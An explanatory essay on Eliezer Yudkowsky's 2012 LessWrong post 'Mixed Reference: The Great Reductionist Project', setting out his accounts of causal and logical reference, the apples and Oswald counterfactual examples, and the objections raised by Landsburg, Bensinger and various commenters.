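# Yudkowsky's "Mixed Reference: The Great Reductionist Project"

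## Two ways a sentence can be about something

*Mixed Reference: The Great Reductionist Project* is an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and artificial intelligence researcher. He published it on 5 December 2012 on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning that he had founded. Yudkowsky argues that physical facts and logic can together make a sentence true when neither could alone. He also proposes that people will eventually be able to express everything meaningful in terms of these two.

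The essay belongs to a series of sixteen posts (a "sequence" on LessWrong), which Yudkowsky (2018) arranged under four headings in *Highly Advanced Epistemology 101 for Beginners*: an introduction, physics and causality, mathematics and logic, and mixed reference. He announced the series as groundwork for another on open problems in Friendly AI, his name for artificial intelligence that stays beneficial to people. An AI has to keep its internal representations matched to the things they stand for, and in a comment under the essay Yudkowsky wrote that he was asking, among other things, which thoughts a designer should want an AI to be able to represent. The essay itself is about older and more general questions of what has to be the case for a sentence to be true and how words become attached to what they are about.

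### Truth as a comparison

Yudkowsky starts from the correspondence theory of truth, on which a belief is true if the world is the way the belief represents it. He illustrates it with a test psychologists give young children. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally returns, she still believes the marble is in the basket. Her belief is a pattern of brain activity and the marble is a plastic ball, so calling the belief false means comparing two very different things. The belief's truth-condition, or what must be the case for it to be true, is that the marble is in the basket.

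Philosophers often picture this using possible worlds, which are all the ways the universe might be. A truth-condition divides these worlds into those where the belief is true and those where it is false. Someone who learns that the marble is in the basket can rule out every world where it is somewhere else.

Some sentences seem to have a truth-condition but don't. Yudkowsky imagines a literature professor who teaches that certain writers are "post-utopians", as shown by their "colonial alienation". The students learn to produce either phrase on hearing the other, and neither phrase connects to anything else. Yudkowsky wanted a test that would rule out such words without ruling out meaningful ones. Verificationists required that a meaningful sentence make a difference to what somebody could observe. He found this too strict, because a photon sent into the gap between galaxies will one day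 be too far away for anything about it to reach us, yet it will still either exist or not. Requiring that some arrangement of atoms make the sentence true is also too strict, since no arrangement of atoms makes quantum mechanics true. His own test relies on cause and effect.

### Following causes back

A causal model is a set of variables joined by arrows. Each variable can be in one of several states. An arrow from "rain" to "wet grass" means that whether it rains affects how likely the grass is to be wet. The arrows never form a loop, because events affect only later events. If two things affect each other over time, the model includes a separate variable for each of them at each moment. In *The Fabric of Real Things*, Yudkowsky asked readers whether they could coherently describe a universe without this kind of structure.

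*Causal Reference* (20 October 2012) uses such models to explain how a thought can refer to a physical thing. Suppose someone keeps going outdoors and finds it either bright and warm or dark and cold. To explain the pattern, she assumes a hidden cause, "Sun", which produces brightness and warmth in state 1 and darkness and cold in state 0. So far "Sun" is a token in her head, and Yudkowsky has to explain why it stands for the sun and not for an anteater in Venezuela.

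The real causes of her experience of brightness trace back to the sun, while its supposed causes in her model trace back to the variable "Sun". The sun and the variable correspond because both chains start from the same experience. Their states must also be matched. If the sun's being visible has a 95 per cent chance of causing a sensation of brightness, then its being visible corresponds to state 1 of the variable. This gives her thought "Sun = 1" a truth-condition. She cannot check the thought by looking inward, but she can make a prediction and observe whether it is wrong.

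The method also works for things we can no longer observe. A spaceship beyond the cosmological horizon can't send us a signal. But we can trace our earlier sightings of it back to its construction, and many other observations back to the rule that matter does not vanish, and then follow the effects forward to the ship.

Causal reference fails for anything that we affect but that never affects us. Suppose that the universe is a computer simulation, and that its programmer has added two variables that change whenever Yudkowsky sneezes but influence nothing. One switches to its second value and the other to its first. Inside the simulation, Yudkowsky wonders whether some variable goes to 1 when he sneezes. Nothing determines which variable he means or which of its values is his "1", because no causal path runs from either variable to his brain. He grants that the variables could exist but concludes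 that nobody inside the simulation could refer to them.

Yudkowsky was arguing against epiphenomenalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the view that "mental events have no effects in the physical world". If experiences don't affect the neurons that move the lips, then they play no part in causing a person to say "I have experiences that affect nothing". Yudkowsky calls such talk gibberish. A commenter under *Causal Reference* replied that epiphenomenalists never expected a brain on its own to mean anything, any more than squiggles of ink do. This reply is fair but limited, because the commenter rejects the causal account of meaning without supplying another. Yudkowsky's argument is persuasive mainly to people who already find the causal account plausible.

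### Pinning down the numbers

Numbers occupy no space and cause no events, so they have no place in any causal model, and nobody can trace an experience back to the number two. Yet "2 + 2 = 4" seems true in a way that "2 + 2 = 3" does not. Yudkowsky presents his solution in *Logical Pinpointing* (2 November 2012) as a conversation with an imaginary logician who has never heard of numbers. Each time the logician learns something about them, he describes a structure that fits what he has learned but is plainly not the numbers.

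The logician first learns that 0 is a number and that every number has a successor, written S, so 1 is S0 and 2 is SS0. He pictures two numbers that are each other's successors, which makes 2 equal to 0. To exclude this loop, his teacher adds that 0 is not the successor of any number. The logician then pictures a chain that runs from 0 to 1 to 2 and back to 1. This gives 0 and 2 the same successor, so the teacher adds that no two numbers share a successor. The chain from 0 can no longer loop back, but there could still be a separate chain with its own starting point. The teacher excludes that by making 0 the only number without a predecessor.

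Two kinds of extra element are still possible. Some may form closed loops separate from the ordinary numbers, where A leads to B, B to C and C to A, and others may form chains with no beginning or end. Mathematicians call these elements nonstandard numbers. The last of Giuseppe Peano's axioms, the principle of induction, is meant to exclude them. It comes in a weaker and a stronger form.

First-order logic, the weaker setting, allows statements about all individual objects but not about all collections of them. Induction here is an endless list of axioms, one for each formula Φ:

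(Φ(0) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → Φ(Sx))) → ∀n Φ(n)

If a formula is true of 0, and true of the successor of any number it is true of, then it is true of every number. In *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers*, Yudkowsky shows how this principle, induction, removes the loops. The formula "x is not equal to SSSx" is true of 0, since 0 is not the successor of any number. If it were false of Sx, then Sx would equal SSSSx, so x would equal SSSx, because numbers with the same successor are the same. So whenever the formula is true of x, it is true of Sx, and by induction no number is its own third successor. The same argument works for loops of any length.

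No choice of first-order axioms can remove the endless chains. We can show this by adding a new name c and the premises that c is not 0, not S0, not SS0, and so on without end. Any finite set of these premises is true of the ordinary numbers if c names a large enough number. By the compactness theorem, a basic result in first-order logic, a list of premises has a model (a structure in which all of them are true) if every finite part of it has one. So some structure satisfies the arithmetical axioms and also contains a c that nobody could reach by counting from 0.

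A program that searches for a contradiction in first-order Peano arithmetic runs forever if the axioms are consistent. But the axioms do not imply that it runs forever, because they also have models in which the program halts at a nonstandard step.

Second-order logic permits statements about all collections of objects, and induction becomes a single axiom:

∀P ((P(0) ∧ ∀x (P(x) → P(Sx))) → ∀n P(n))

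P ranges over every collection of numbers, whether or not any formula defines it. One such collection consists of 0, its successor, the successor of that, and so on. It contains 0 and the successor of each of its members, so by the induction axiom it contains every number, and no number can belong to a separate chain. Any two structures that satisfy the second-order axioms match element for element. Yudkowsky concludes that the axioms single out one structure, in which each arithmetical statement is already true or false. On this account, a mathematician who writes down axioms is specifying which objects she means, rather than guessing at facts about objects people had already identified. Logical pinpointing therefore fixes what statements about numbers refer to, as tracing causes does for statements about the sun.

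### Landsburg's objection

Steven Landsburg, an economist trained in mathematics, replied on his blog the same month. In *Accounting for Numbers*, Landsburg (2012) doubted that anyone could understand logic without understanding numbers, since a proof is a sequence of steps and anyone who grasps sequences already knows a lot about numbers. A reader of the blog, Keshav Srinivasan, asked whether someone has to understand what a proof is to carry one out, which somewhat weakens that objection. Landsburg's main objection is harder to answer. He takes logic to be a mechanical procedure that depends on the form of sentences and not on their meaning. No mechanical list of rules yields everything that follows from the second-order axioms, so anyone who wants all the consequences must understand what "every collection" means. Yudkowsky had hoped to get the meaning of number words from inference, but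 Landsburg wrote that in second-order logic "meaning comes first". The theorem that the axioms fit only one structure is also a theorem of set theory, so Yudkowsky had replaced a puzzle about numbers with one about sets.

The complaint has a long history in philosophy. Turner (2018), in *What's So Bad about Second-Order Logic?*, traces its popularity to W. V. Quine, who called second-order logic "set theory in sheep's clothing". Florio and Incurvati (2019), in *Metalogic and the Overgeneration Argument*, argue that one prominent version comes mainly from the alleged entanglement of second-order logic with mathematics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* explains that the standard interpretation assumes "every set of objects" has a fixed meaning, which Landsburg does not grant without argument.

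Landsburg's view is that numbers are "out there" and that people intuit them directly. Several replies criticized this view. One blog reader, Ken B, pointed out that Landsburg credits human intuition with great powers but doesn't let it use second-order logic. Yudkowsky asked Landsburg whether he thought humans were uncomputable, and Landsburg said no. Neither pursued the point there, but if a brain is a computable process, its intuitions about numbers cannot supply all the truths that a mechanical procedure misses. Landsburg had also written that no computer can check second-order proofs. He later allowed that a computer can check any proof whose rules someone has specified, but no one can specify enough rules to prove every consequence.

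On LessWrong, a reader defended the second-order axiom on more modest grounds. Suppose two people agree on an elaborate proof that a certain collection contains 0 and the successor of each of its members. If one of them says it contains only the "small" natural numbers, the other can answer that this is not what "natural number" means. People who agree on which collections exist can use the axiom to settle which objects to call the numbers. Another reader objected that ordinary set theory does this too, and that people who disagree about which collections exist may end up with different "numbers". The first reader conceded that nothing removes that ambiguity.

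Yudkowsky returned to the question in the last post of the sequence, *Second-Order Logic: The Controversy*, a dialogue in which he gives the sceptic strong arguments. The sceptic explains that the usual proof rules for second-order logic prove exactly what a suitable first-order theory proves, one with two sorts of object, numbers and collections of numbers. The extra power comes from trusting that "all collections" really covers all of them. Yudkowsky replies with an argument from physics. He expects that no machine will ever find a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, because he believes that time contains only standard moments, each finitely many steps from the start. The sceptic answers that first-order set theory supports the same prediction. Yudkowsky asks why physical time should conform to whichever theory is strongest, unless everyone is already assuming standard time. Neither argument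 seems decisive to me, and Yudkowsky ends by admitting that a worked-out version of his view might look just like believing in a first-order set theory.

### Truth and derivability

A commenter on *Mixed Reference* raised a different objection. Yudkowsky had called physical statements "true" and logical ones "valid". The commenter replied that validity belongs to arguments, and that the property Yudkowsky needs for a single statement is derivability, which depends on the chosen axioms and rules. The commenter's example was the continuum hypothesis, the conjecture that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, neither prove nor refute it. A statement can therefore be provable, refutable or neither, whereas a statement judged by its correspondence to the world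 can only be true or false.

Yudkowsky can use pinpointing to answer the point about rules. Someone who changes the axioms is talking about a different structure, so their statements do not conflict with statements about the original one. The continuum hypothesis is harder to handle, because it forces a choice between two senses of "follows from the axioms" that Yudkowsky's account does not separate. A statement may be true in every structure that satisfies the axioms, or someone may be able to derive it from them by rules. According to Schwarz, logicians could prove that their rules matched the first sense only after the development of model theory, the study of such structures. In first-order logic the two senses agree, but the axioms fit many structures. Second-order axioms can fit just one structure, but the two senses no longer agree. A logician who commented on Yudkowsky's final dialogue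 described the resulting disagreement: supporters of second-order logic hold that the continuum hypothesis is true or false but that we lack the means to find out which, while critics hold that it is too vague to be either.

This makes no difference for simple calculations. A short first-order derivation proves that two times three is six, so it is true in every model of the axioms, including nonstandard ones. The central example in *Mixed Reference*, which uses piles of apples, needs nothing stronger. Problems arise with some statements about all numbers, such as the statement that a given program never halts. For these, a listener can work out from Yudkowsky's axioms which structure he means only if the listener already understands "every collection", and no computer program could list everything that follows from those axioms.

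## How physics and logic combine in one sentence

In *Mixed Reference*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a table with two piles of apples, one of two apples and one of three. He says that if we multiplied the numbers of apples in the two piles, we'd get six. Causal reference can pick out the apples and logical pinpointing can specify multiplication, but neither alone explains why the statement is true.

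Yudkowsky argues that the sentence isn't purely physical, because there is no six in the laws of physics or on the table, which holds only five apples. He cites Terry Pratchett's novel *Hogfather*, in which Death invites someone to grind the universe to powder, sieve it and find one atom of justice. Grinding up the apples wouldn't yield an atom of sixness either. A commenter replied that it wouldn't yield an atom of time or a molecule of velocity, though both belong to physics. Sieving is therefore a poor test of what is physical. Yudkowsky has a stronger argument that the sentence isn't purely logical, which is that eating an apple would lower the product to four or three, depending on the pile, but couldn't change a truth of pure mathematics.

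### From the table to the six

Yudkowsky gets from the table to the number six in four steps. The speaker first finds the table by causal reference. She then separates the apples from everything else there. Next she counts each pile, going from apple to apple and marking the ones she has counted. Finally, she multiplies the two counts.

The last three steps can be written as functions. Let w be a possible world, g(w) the pair of counts in that world, and f the function that multiplies a pair. The remark is true in w exactly when

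f(g(w)) = 6

In the actual world, g(w) is (2, 3), and f gives 6. The other pairs that satisfy the equation are (3, 2), (1, 6) and (6, 1). Someone who believes the remark without seeing the table can rule out every world where the piles hold two and four apples, or where one pile is empty, but can't tell which of the four pairs is real. The remark therefore carries information about the physical world. Yudkowsky calls this running a logical function over the physical universe.

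A longer sentence would be true in exactly the same worlds without mentioning multiplication: "There is one apple in the first pile and six in the second, or two and three, or three and two, or six and one." Whether the actual world is on this list depends on the apples. Arithmetic determines which pairs belong on it, so no experiment with apples could show that (2, 4) should have been included.

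One commenter objected that two apples times three apples should be six "square apples", just as metres times metres are square metres. Yudkowsky replied that he had carefully specified multiplying the numbers, not the piles. Another commenter thought multiplication was a good choice because, with addition, a determined reader could push the piles together, count the apples and miss the logical step.

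The apples on the table and the axioms determine the right answer, even if the speaker miscounts the apples or thinks that two threes are five. She can make these mistakes because her brain works from a model supplied by her eyes and multiplies using some internal version of the axioms. A third reader wanted Yudkowsky to say that the function runs over a *model* of the universe. As an account of truth, that would be a mistake, because a speaker who hallucinated an extra apple would then make her own false statement true.

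### Apples in a world of particles

Sorting is the hardest step, because fundamental physics has no term for an apple. Yudkowsky compares the apples to a Boeing 747. Physicists use the same fundamental theory for the airliner's flight as for collisions between gold nuclei in a particle accelerator, but engineers can simulate the flight on a computer without representing a single quark. This doesn't mean that the plane contains something besides quarks, or that "this 747 has wings" is false. The sentence is true if the plane's particles are in any of an enormous number of arrangements that count as having wings. "There are some apples on the table" works the same way, and the arrangements that make it true include both red apples and green ones.

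Yudkowsky had set out this view earlier in *Reductive Reference*. People describe the world at many levels, such as hands, fingers and atoms, but reality has only one level. General relativity applies even to an artillery shell, though its answer differs from that of Newton's laws only at the fourteenth decimal place. Yudkowsky once met a man who thought relativity would give the wrong answer for the shell, because Newton's laws govern slow objects. Newton's laws are a shortcut, and so is the word "wings". An engineer's model of a plane includes wings explicitly, while the plane's physics includes them only implicitly, but the plane would still fall without them.

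Nobody can write down the sorting function g. Yudkowsky calls a word like "snow" a promissory note. Speakers can tell most snow from most other things, and they assume that some simple boundary among particle arrangements explains how they do it. They may wrongly count plastic snow as snow, but somebody who knew all the physics would see a tight cluster of genuine cases and redraw the boundary around it. So g stands for something people can do but can't define. The Great Reductionist Project requires more, since Yudkowsky wants both physical and logical references described in computable or logical form.

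A reader of *Mixed Reference* doubted that there was a problem here. Under the logician Alfred Tarski's schema, "those are apples" is true if and only if those are apples. Yudkowsky accepts the schema, but it uses "apples" on both sides, so it doesn't specify which arrangements of particles are apples.

The same reader had two better objections. Suppose growers cross apples with pears and produce a row of fruit that runs gradually from one to the other. If someone says "that is an apple" about a fruit in the middle, the statement seems either to have no truth value or to have one that nobody could ever discover. Neither option is attractive. Another reader replied that a sorting function can return a degree instead of yes or no.

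This reply works, but it means that f(g(w)) = 6 no longer divides the possible worlds cleanly in two, and Yudkowsky would have to allow for borderline worlds. When the middle fruit replaces one of the three apples, the product is six if it counts as an apple and four if it doesn't. The arithmetic is definite in both cases, so all the vagueness comes from sorting the fruit. Anyone who wants to explain "there are three apples in that pile" has the same difficulty, so it is not a special problem for mixed reference.

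The second objection concerns things that depend on their history. A perfect counterfeit of a ten-dollar bill has the same arrangement of matter as a real one, so no function of the paper alone could distinguish them. The reply was that w covers the whole history of the universe, including who printed each note. This answers the objection and fits Yudkowsky's view, which already relies on causal histories to explain reference. But it makes the sorting function much more complicated, because to recognize a genuine banknote, the function would have to pick out governments and printing offices among the particles as well as pieces of paper.

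### If Oswald didn't, and if he hadn't

Anyone can walk up to the table and count the apples. Yudkowsky's next example is about something that never happened, and he uses it to show how easily people bring in a third kind of stuff without noticing. He compares two sentences:

- If Lee Harvey Oswald didn't shoot John F. Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Lee Harvey Oswald hadn't shot John F. Kennedy, someone else would have.

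The first seems true, because somebody certainly shot Kennedy, while the second seems false unless a conspiracy had a second gunman in reserve. Philosophers call the first an indicative conditional and the second a subjunctive or counterfactual conditional.

A small made-up model shows where the difference comes from. Let O mean that Oswald shoots Kennedy, X that someone else does, and K that somebody does. K is true if O or X is true. X has a probability of 0.001, whether or not Oswald shoots.

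For the first sentence, suppose we learn that somebody shot Kennedy and that it wasn't Oswald. Another shooter is then the only possibility left:

P(X | K, not O) = 1

The second sentence calls for counterfactual surgery. We begin with what we believe about the actual world, where O and K are both true. Oswald's shot is enough to explain K, so these facts tell us nothing about X, which stays at 0.001. Then we cut O off from whatever caused it, set it to false and recompute K. Now K is true only if X is:

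P(K | do(not O)) = 0.001

The "do" marks a value that we set by hand rather than learned. Learning that Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy would give us evidence about who did, but setting his shot to false gives us no evidence about anyone else.

The result is a probability, whereas Yudkowsky calls the second sentence false. The two are consistent if 0.001 measures our ignorance of whether a second gunman was about to fire. In that case there is a fact of the matter, and if there was no such gunman, surgery shows that the sentence is false. If the 0.001 is an irreducible chance, the sentence is only very improbable. The philosopher Ernest Adams discussed a similar pair of sentences in 1970. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals*, he claimed only that one of his sentences was justified and the other wasn't, and denied that conditionals can be true or false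 at all. Yudkowsky can't avoid the problem this way, because he wants to give such sentences truth-conditions.

### What makes the counterfactual true

A causal model is often said to differ from a list of correlations because it also implies counterfactuals. Yudkowsky thinks these counterfactuals are true because the model is true, whereas some people hold the reverse. There is no universe in which Oswald held his fire, so "nobody else would have shot Kennedy" has nothing to correspond to. Yudkowsky suggests that people overlook this because their brains perform the surgery on the model so quickly that the result feels like any other fact.

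In Yudkowsky's view, the causal model must first match the actual universe. The rules of surgery on that model then yield the counterfactual, much as multiplication yields the six. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, nobody else would have" is therefore a mixed reference, combining the physical structure of the actual world with the logical operation of surgery.

Changing the constructed model shows why the physical part matters. Suppose a conspirator watches Oswald and shoots only if Oswald doesn't. The shooting itself is unchanged, since only Oswald fires. But surgery now makes the conspirator fire, and K becomes certain. The two models differ on a physical fact, namely whether a man with a rifle and instructions was waiting.

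*Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?*, a later post, defines a causal model by its counterfactuals, using the example of a resistor connected to a power supply. With suitable settings, a supply that holds the voltage fixed and one that holds the current fixed produce identical readings. On this account, their causal models differ because the supplies would behave differently if somebody inserted another resistor.

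Yudkowsky could answer that an engineer who opened the two supplies could tell them apart by their circuits. But the engineer would have to know what the components do, which seems to include knowing what they would do under other conditions. *Mixed Reference* doesn't explain how to compare an arrow in a causal model with the actual world without relying on such knowledge, and this is the weakest point in its treatment of counterfactuals. If no such comparison is possible, the argument is circular.

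### Three replies about other worlds

Some readers thought Yudkowsky had made counterfactuals look more mysterious than they are. One commenter said a logician needs only to show that a system of counterfactuals is consistent, by describing a mathematical structure that satisfies it. The counterfactual worlds are then parts of that structure. The commenter added that in an electronic circuit we can even visit them. To find out what the output would have been if a certain OR gate had been an AND gate, we can replace the gate and look.

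Both points support Yudkowsky's argument more than they weaken it. A logician can describe a consistent structure for the lone gunman and another for the conspiracy, so consistency can't determine which one applies to Kennedy's assassination. Swapping the gate produces a new event in the actual world, and it answers the original question only because engineers know that the other gates stay the same. The commenter recognized that people often lack this knowledge, for example with patients whose bodies doctors don't fully understand.

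Other readers were surprised because Yudkowsky had long defended the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, according to which the universe constantly branches and every branch is real. Presumably Oswald didn't shoot in some of those branches. One reader suggested that counterfactuals could be facts about such branches, which would make the Great Reductionist Project much easier.

This is awkward for Yudkowsky's flat statement that no counterfactual universes exist, but it doesn't give counterfactuals the right truth-conditions. Selecting the branches where Oswald didn't shoot resembles *learning* that he didn't. In some of them he may have stayed at home because a better marksman had taken over the job, and surgery is supposed to exclude that kind of connection. This approach would also need a rule for choosing the relevant branches and a way to weight them by their quantum probabilities,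 which Yudkowsky regards as unexplained. Another commenter pointed out that people would still talk about counterfactuals even if there were only one, deterministic world.

The third reply began when one commenter put the probability that someone else would have shot Kennedy at about 0.1, since many people have tried to kill presidents. A second commenter considered offering a bet, then realized that he agreed with the estimate and that nobody could settle the bet. A third concluded that if no one can settle a bet on a statement, no one can find out whether it is true, however much physics and logic they use.

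Commenters replied that a bet could be settled only on a causal model. Somebody could study past assassination attempts and estimate how likely it was that another person would have tried and succeeded. One commenter invented figures of 82 per cent for an attempt and 63 per cent for its success, which give about a 52 per cent chance that another person would have succeeded. Another commenter noted that this procedure settles a bet about the model. Yudkowsky can accept this because he holds that an untestable statement may still be true, such as one about a spaceship that has passed out of sight for ever.

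The third commenter also asked whether "Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy" means that Oswald missed, that Kennedy took another route, or that Oswald grew up to be an upstanding citizen. This is harder to answer because surgery requires a particular variable in a particular model, and each of these possibilities sets a different variable. Two people could agree on every physical fact and still disagree about the counterfactual because they had different surgeries in mind.

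In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, a counterfactual question can have an exact answer. A commenter proposed going back to an earlier state of the grid, erasing a glider (a small pattern that travels across it) and running the game forward again. This determines what would have happened without the glider, because it specifies which cells to change and when. English speakers usually leave those details to context, so a counterfactual in ordinary speech may have no definite truth-condition until someone fills them in.

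### A notation for sentences

More than twelve years after the essay, *Introduction to Representing Sentences as Logical Statements* (Towards_Keeperhood, 2025) tried to translate ordinary English into a formal language based on predicate logic, the logic of objects, their properties and their relations. The post lists the Great Reductionist Project under related work but doesn't discuss it. It might still have supplied what Yudkowsky left out, since he also wants to express sentences in logical form.

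Towards_Keeperhood gives a notation for who did what and when, and argues that sentences about events need no special category of things called events. "John ate the cake" becomes, roughly, "John's eating the cake caused the cake not to exist." Towards_Keeperhood doesn't work out a definition of CAUSES, the causal step in the apple example, beyond referring to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causality. The post also leaves open how predicates connect with what people observe, which is the sorting step in that example.

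The notation also blurs the distinction between causal claims and counterfactuals, which matters in the Oswald example. Towards_Keeperhood gives a single translation for "the glass fell because the cat jumped on the table" and "if the cat hadn't jumped on the table, the glass wouldn't have fallen". But if a second conspirator had been ready to kill Kennedy in case Oswald didn't, Kennedy would have died because Oswald shot him, yet it would be false that he would have lived if Oswald hadn't.

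A commenter called cubefox came closer to Yudkowsky's method. Towards_Keeperhood had written a formula in which an apple on "Table342" causes someone to see an apple. Cubefox objected that a name like "Table342" presupposes that exactly one such table exists, whereas a person who is hallucinating could have the same belief. Cubefox proposed starting from the experience instead: there is something that is an apple, is green and is causing this experience. This is close to causal reference in logical notation, although "apple" still has to be explained.

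## Are two kinds of reference enough?

The examples of the apples and Kennedy's assassination show that some sentences need both physics and logic. In *Mixed Reference*, Yudkowsky also claims that no sentence needs anything else. The Great Reductionist Project is the work of expressing meaningful sentences by combining physical and logical references. The Great Reductionist Thesis is that people will eventually be able to express everything meaningful this way.

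Yudkowsky also requires both kinds of reference to have an "effective" or "formal" description, in computable or logical form, but wrote that he hadn't had time to go into this. One reader asked whether the requirement assumed that the physical universe is computable, and another suggested that our brains couldn't use a description that only an uncomputable procedure could apply. Yudkowsky's own comment is more permissive, because he notes that logic can specify more than a computer can calculate. A short formula can define the set of programs that never halt, though no computer could list them all. So a universe that no computer could simulate might still meet his requirement if axioms described it.

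### Spotting a third kind of stuff

Yudkowsky uses the limit of two kinds of reference to find unfinished explanations. If people can explain something only by adding a third kind of stuff, he concludes that they still have work to do, not that they are talking nonsense.

Yudkowsky's first example is the Born probabilities of quantum mechanics. The Schrödinger equation describes how complex numbers called amplitudes change over time, without any randomness. The probability of seeing an outcome is the square of its amplitude's size, so amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8 give probabilities of 0.36 and 0.64. On the many-worlds interpretation, however, both outcomes happen, each in its own branch, so it is unclear what the 0.36 measures. One branch seems less real than the other, and he calls this unexplained degree of realness "magical reality fluid".

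Physicists could make the squaring rule a basic law. Yudkowsky objects that the law could just as easily have used the power 1.99999, and that sentences would then refer to degrees of realness as well as to physics and logic. The remark about 1.99999 is unfair, since the Schrödinger equation keeps the total of the squares constant but generally not the total of other powers. This makes the square the natural quantity to calculate. But that doesn't explain why people should expect to find themselves in one branch more than another, so the main objection stands.

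One commenter defended a rival interpretation, Bohmian mechanics, and gave it a probability of about 20 per cent. In this theory, particles always have definite positions and a wave guides them. Only one outcome happens, and the probabilities reflect our ignorance of where the particles started. If the theory is right, this particular third kind of stuff doesn't exist, so no one has to reduce it.

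Degrees of realness also come up in anthropic reasoning, which concerns what people should expect to experience given that they exist as observers. Making more copies of a person seems to make the copies' experiences more likely. This leads to the problem of Boltzmann brains, which form by chance from the random motion of particles, with false memories, and fall apart almost at once. A large enough universe could contain many that share Yudkowsky's present memories. He wants to say that copies of him with a real past are more common, but he can't see how to say so without degrees of realness. Every proposed reduction he had seen either used a third kind of stuff or implied that his experiences should dissolve into chaos in the next instant.

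A commenter replied that expecting something is a mental act, which people should perform only when it is useful. Suppose a prisoner strapped down in a metal box will be freed only if a million-sided die lands on one. He will almost certainly stay in the box, but he can do nothing about that, so he should plan for his release. Boltzmann brains can't do anything either, so there is no point in expecting to be one. Another reader objected that this changes the meaning of "expect". The commenter then allowed that a prediction of chaos might be correct, but said it would make no difference to anyone's decisions. This is good practical advice, but Yudkowsky wanted to know whether the prediction was true.

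*Algorithmic Idealism*, a more recent approach, starts from what an agent should expect to observe next. On this view, the Boltzmann brain problem arises because people try to work this out from an external description of the world. Yudkowsky starts from such a description, so he would have to reverse his order of explanation to adopt this approach.

Some philosophers take qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the way red looks, to be fundamental, which adds experiences to physical laws and logic. One defender of this view described a torch that throws a red dot on a wall. Even if scientists found that the dot appears exactly when the torch is on, the dot wouldn't be a torch. Likewise, a pattern of neurons might cause the experience of red without being that experience. The comparison shows that a correlation isn't a reduction. But the defender also said that physicists could reduce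 the dot to light waves and the atoms of the wall, so the comparison leaves open whether someone could reduce experiences to something else.

Yudkowsky considers free will an easier case. Naive theories of it contain physics, logic and a third thing called "choices".

### Reducing is not deleting

Yudkowsky warns against getting from three kinds of stuff to two by deleting one. Someone who deletes choices from the naive theory of free will is left with people who are slaves to physics, as if physics were an outside force pushing them around. In a successful reduction, a choice is itself a physical process, and people still make choices.

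Yudkowsky compares the two operations to getting the gnomes out of a haunted mine and unmaking a rainbow, both images from a poem by Keats. The mine never had any gnomes, but a person who learns how raindrops bend light can still see the rainbow. Causes turned out to be like the rainbow. Until researchers invented causal models, people could give only vague answers when asked what a cause was, but they would have been wrong to conclude that nothing caused anything.

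### Why two?

The first comment under the essay asked "Why two?" Others complained that Yudkowsky had given two examples of reference and then went on as if he had shown there were no more. One wrote that he could have called this essay, the third on reference, "Experiences: the Third Kind of Stuff" without contradicting anything he had said before.

Yudkowsky replied that the number of kinds might eventually fall to one, if somebody reduced logic to physics or physics to mathematics. He also admitted that his picture of the world still contained magical reality fluid, and that people might never reduce it. He argued for two because people had got down to "two crisp things", and every proposed third thing was less crisp.

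This is a reason to prefer two kinds for now, but it doesn't show that two is the limit. One reader thought people would have better luck clarifying the third thing than reducing it to the other two. The Born rule is already as precise as any equation in physics, but it's unclear what its numbers measure. If somebody explained that clearly without reducing it, Yudkowsky's argument would support three kinds. Another commenter suggested treating "no more than two" as an empirical hypothesis, since nobody has proved it.

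When asked how confident he was in the thesis, Yudkowsky answered that if it had been right 300 times, people should strongly expect it to be right the next time, but should also see a substantial chance of a failure before the thousandth. After 300 successes and no failures, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, gives a 99.7 per cent chance of success on the next occasion but only about a 30 per cent chance of 700 more in a row.

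Another commenter accused him of cheating, because he could reclassify every failure as a reduction that nobody had worked out yet. Yudkowsky then offered a bet. He gave the whole project about a 50 per cent chance of working. A reduction to one kind of stuff would count as success, and a need for magical reality fluid as failure. He was 95 per cent confident that the thesis would be right about anthropics and reality fluid, and more than 99 per cent confident about things that confused him less. For free will, he didn't know whom he would accept as a judge, because he considered the issue settled.

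### Everything true, or everything meaningful?

The longest argument in the essay's comments was between Rob Bensinger, another LessWrong writer, and a commenter called Esar. Esar took the thesis literally, as a claim about every meaningful statement, true or false. Bensinger thought Yudkowsky must have meant only the true ones. He argued that theories that contradict the thesis seem meaningful, and that Yudkowsky could hardly give the thesis a 50 per cent chance if its denial were meaningless.

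Esar then argued that the claim about true statements entails the claim about false ones:

1. Every true statement has an expression in physics and logic.
2. If a statement is false, its negation is true, so its negation has such an expression.
3. Putting "not" in front of that expression gives an expression of the original false statement.

Suppose that "there are no ghosts" is true and that a ghost is by definition something non-physical. If we can express that first claim using only physics and logic, we can also express "there are ghosts", which seems to be about something beyond both.

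Bensinger accepted the argument but not its conclusion, and so gave up the claim that every true statement has such an expression. He proposed a weaker thesis, that every true statement *follows* from the physical and logical truths together with the meanings of any other words in it. To derive "there are no ghosts", he added a "totality fact", which says that nothing exists beyond what the physical description lists. In a toy universe of particles (P) and points of spacetime (C), the totality fact is

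∀x (P(x) ∨ C(x))

If "ghost" (G) means something that is neither, then

∀x (G(x) → (¬P(x) ∧ ¬C(x)))

and it follows that nothing is a ghost.

Esar worried that this was circular, since we would have to know there are no ghosts before we could assert the totality fact. Bensinger replied that the totality fact is itself a physical fact, and that we infer it because physical categories successfully account for everything we find. Even a description of a two-inch cube needs a small fact of this kind. A list of the points the cube fills shows only that it is at least that big, so we have to add that it stops there.

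Weakening the thesis answers the charge of circularity but leaves it short of the Great Reductionist Project's goal, because we can then derive a sentence about ghosts without translating the word "ghost".

Yudkowsky was alarmed that Bensinger had rejected the original claim about true statements, because Bensinger seemed to him to be inferring the existence of non-physical things from a point about meaning. He thought such a discovery should require something like a particle accelerator. Bensinger answered that a truth without a physical translation need not be about a non-physical thing. He was more confident that physicalism was true than that its opponents were talking nonsense, and he didn't want the first claim to depend on the second. That seems right to me, since people can deny that ghosts exist without first settling what "ghost" could mean.

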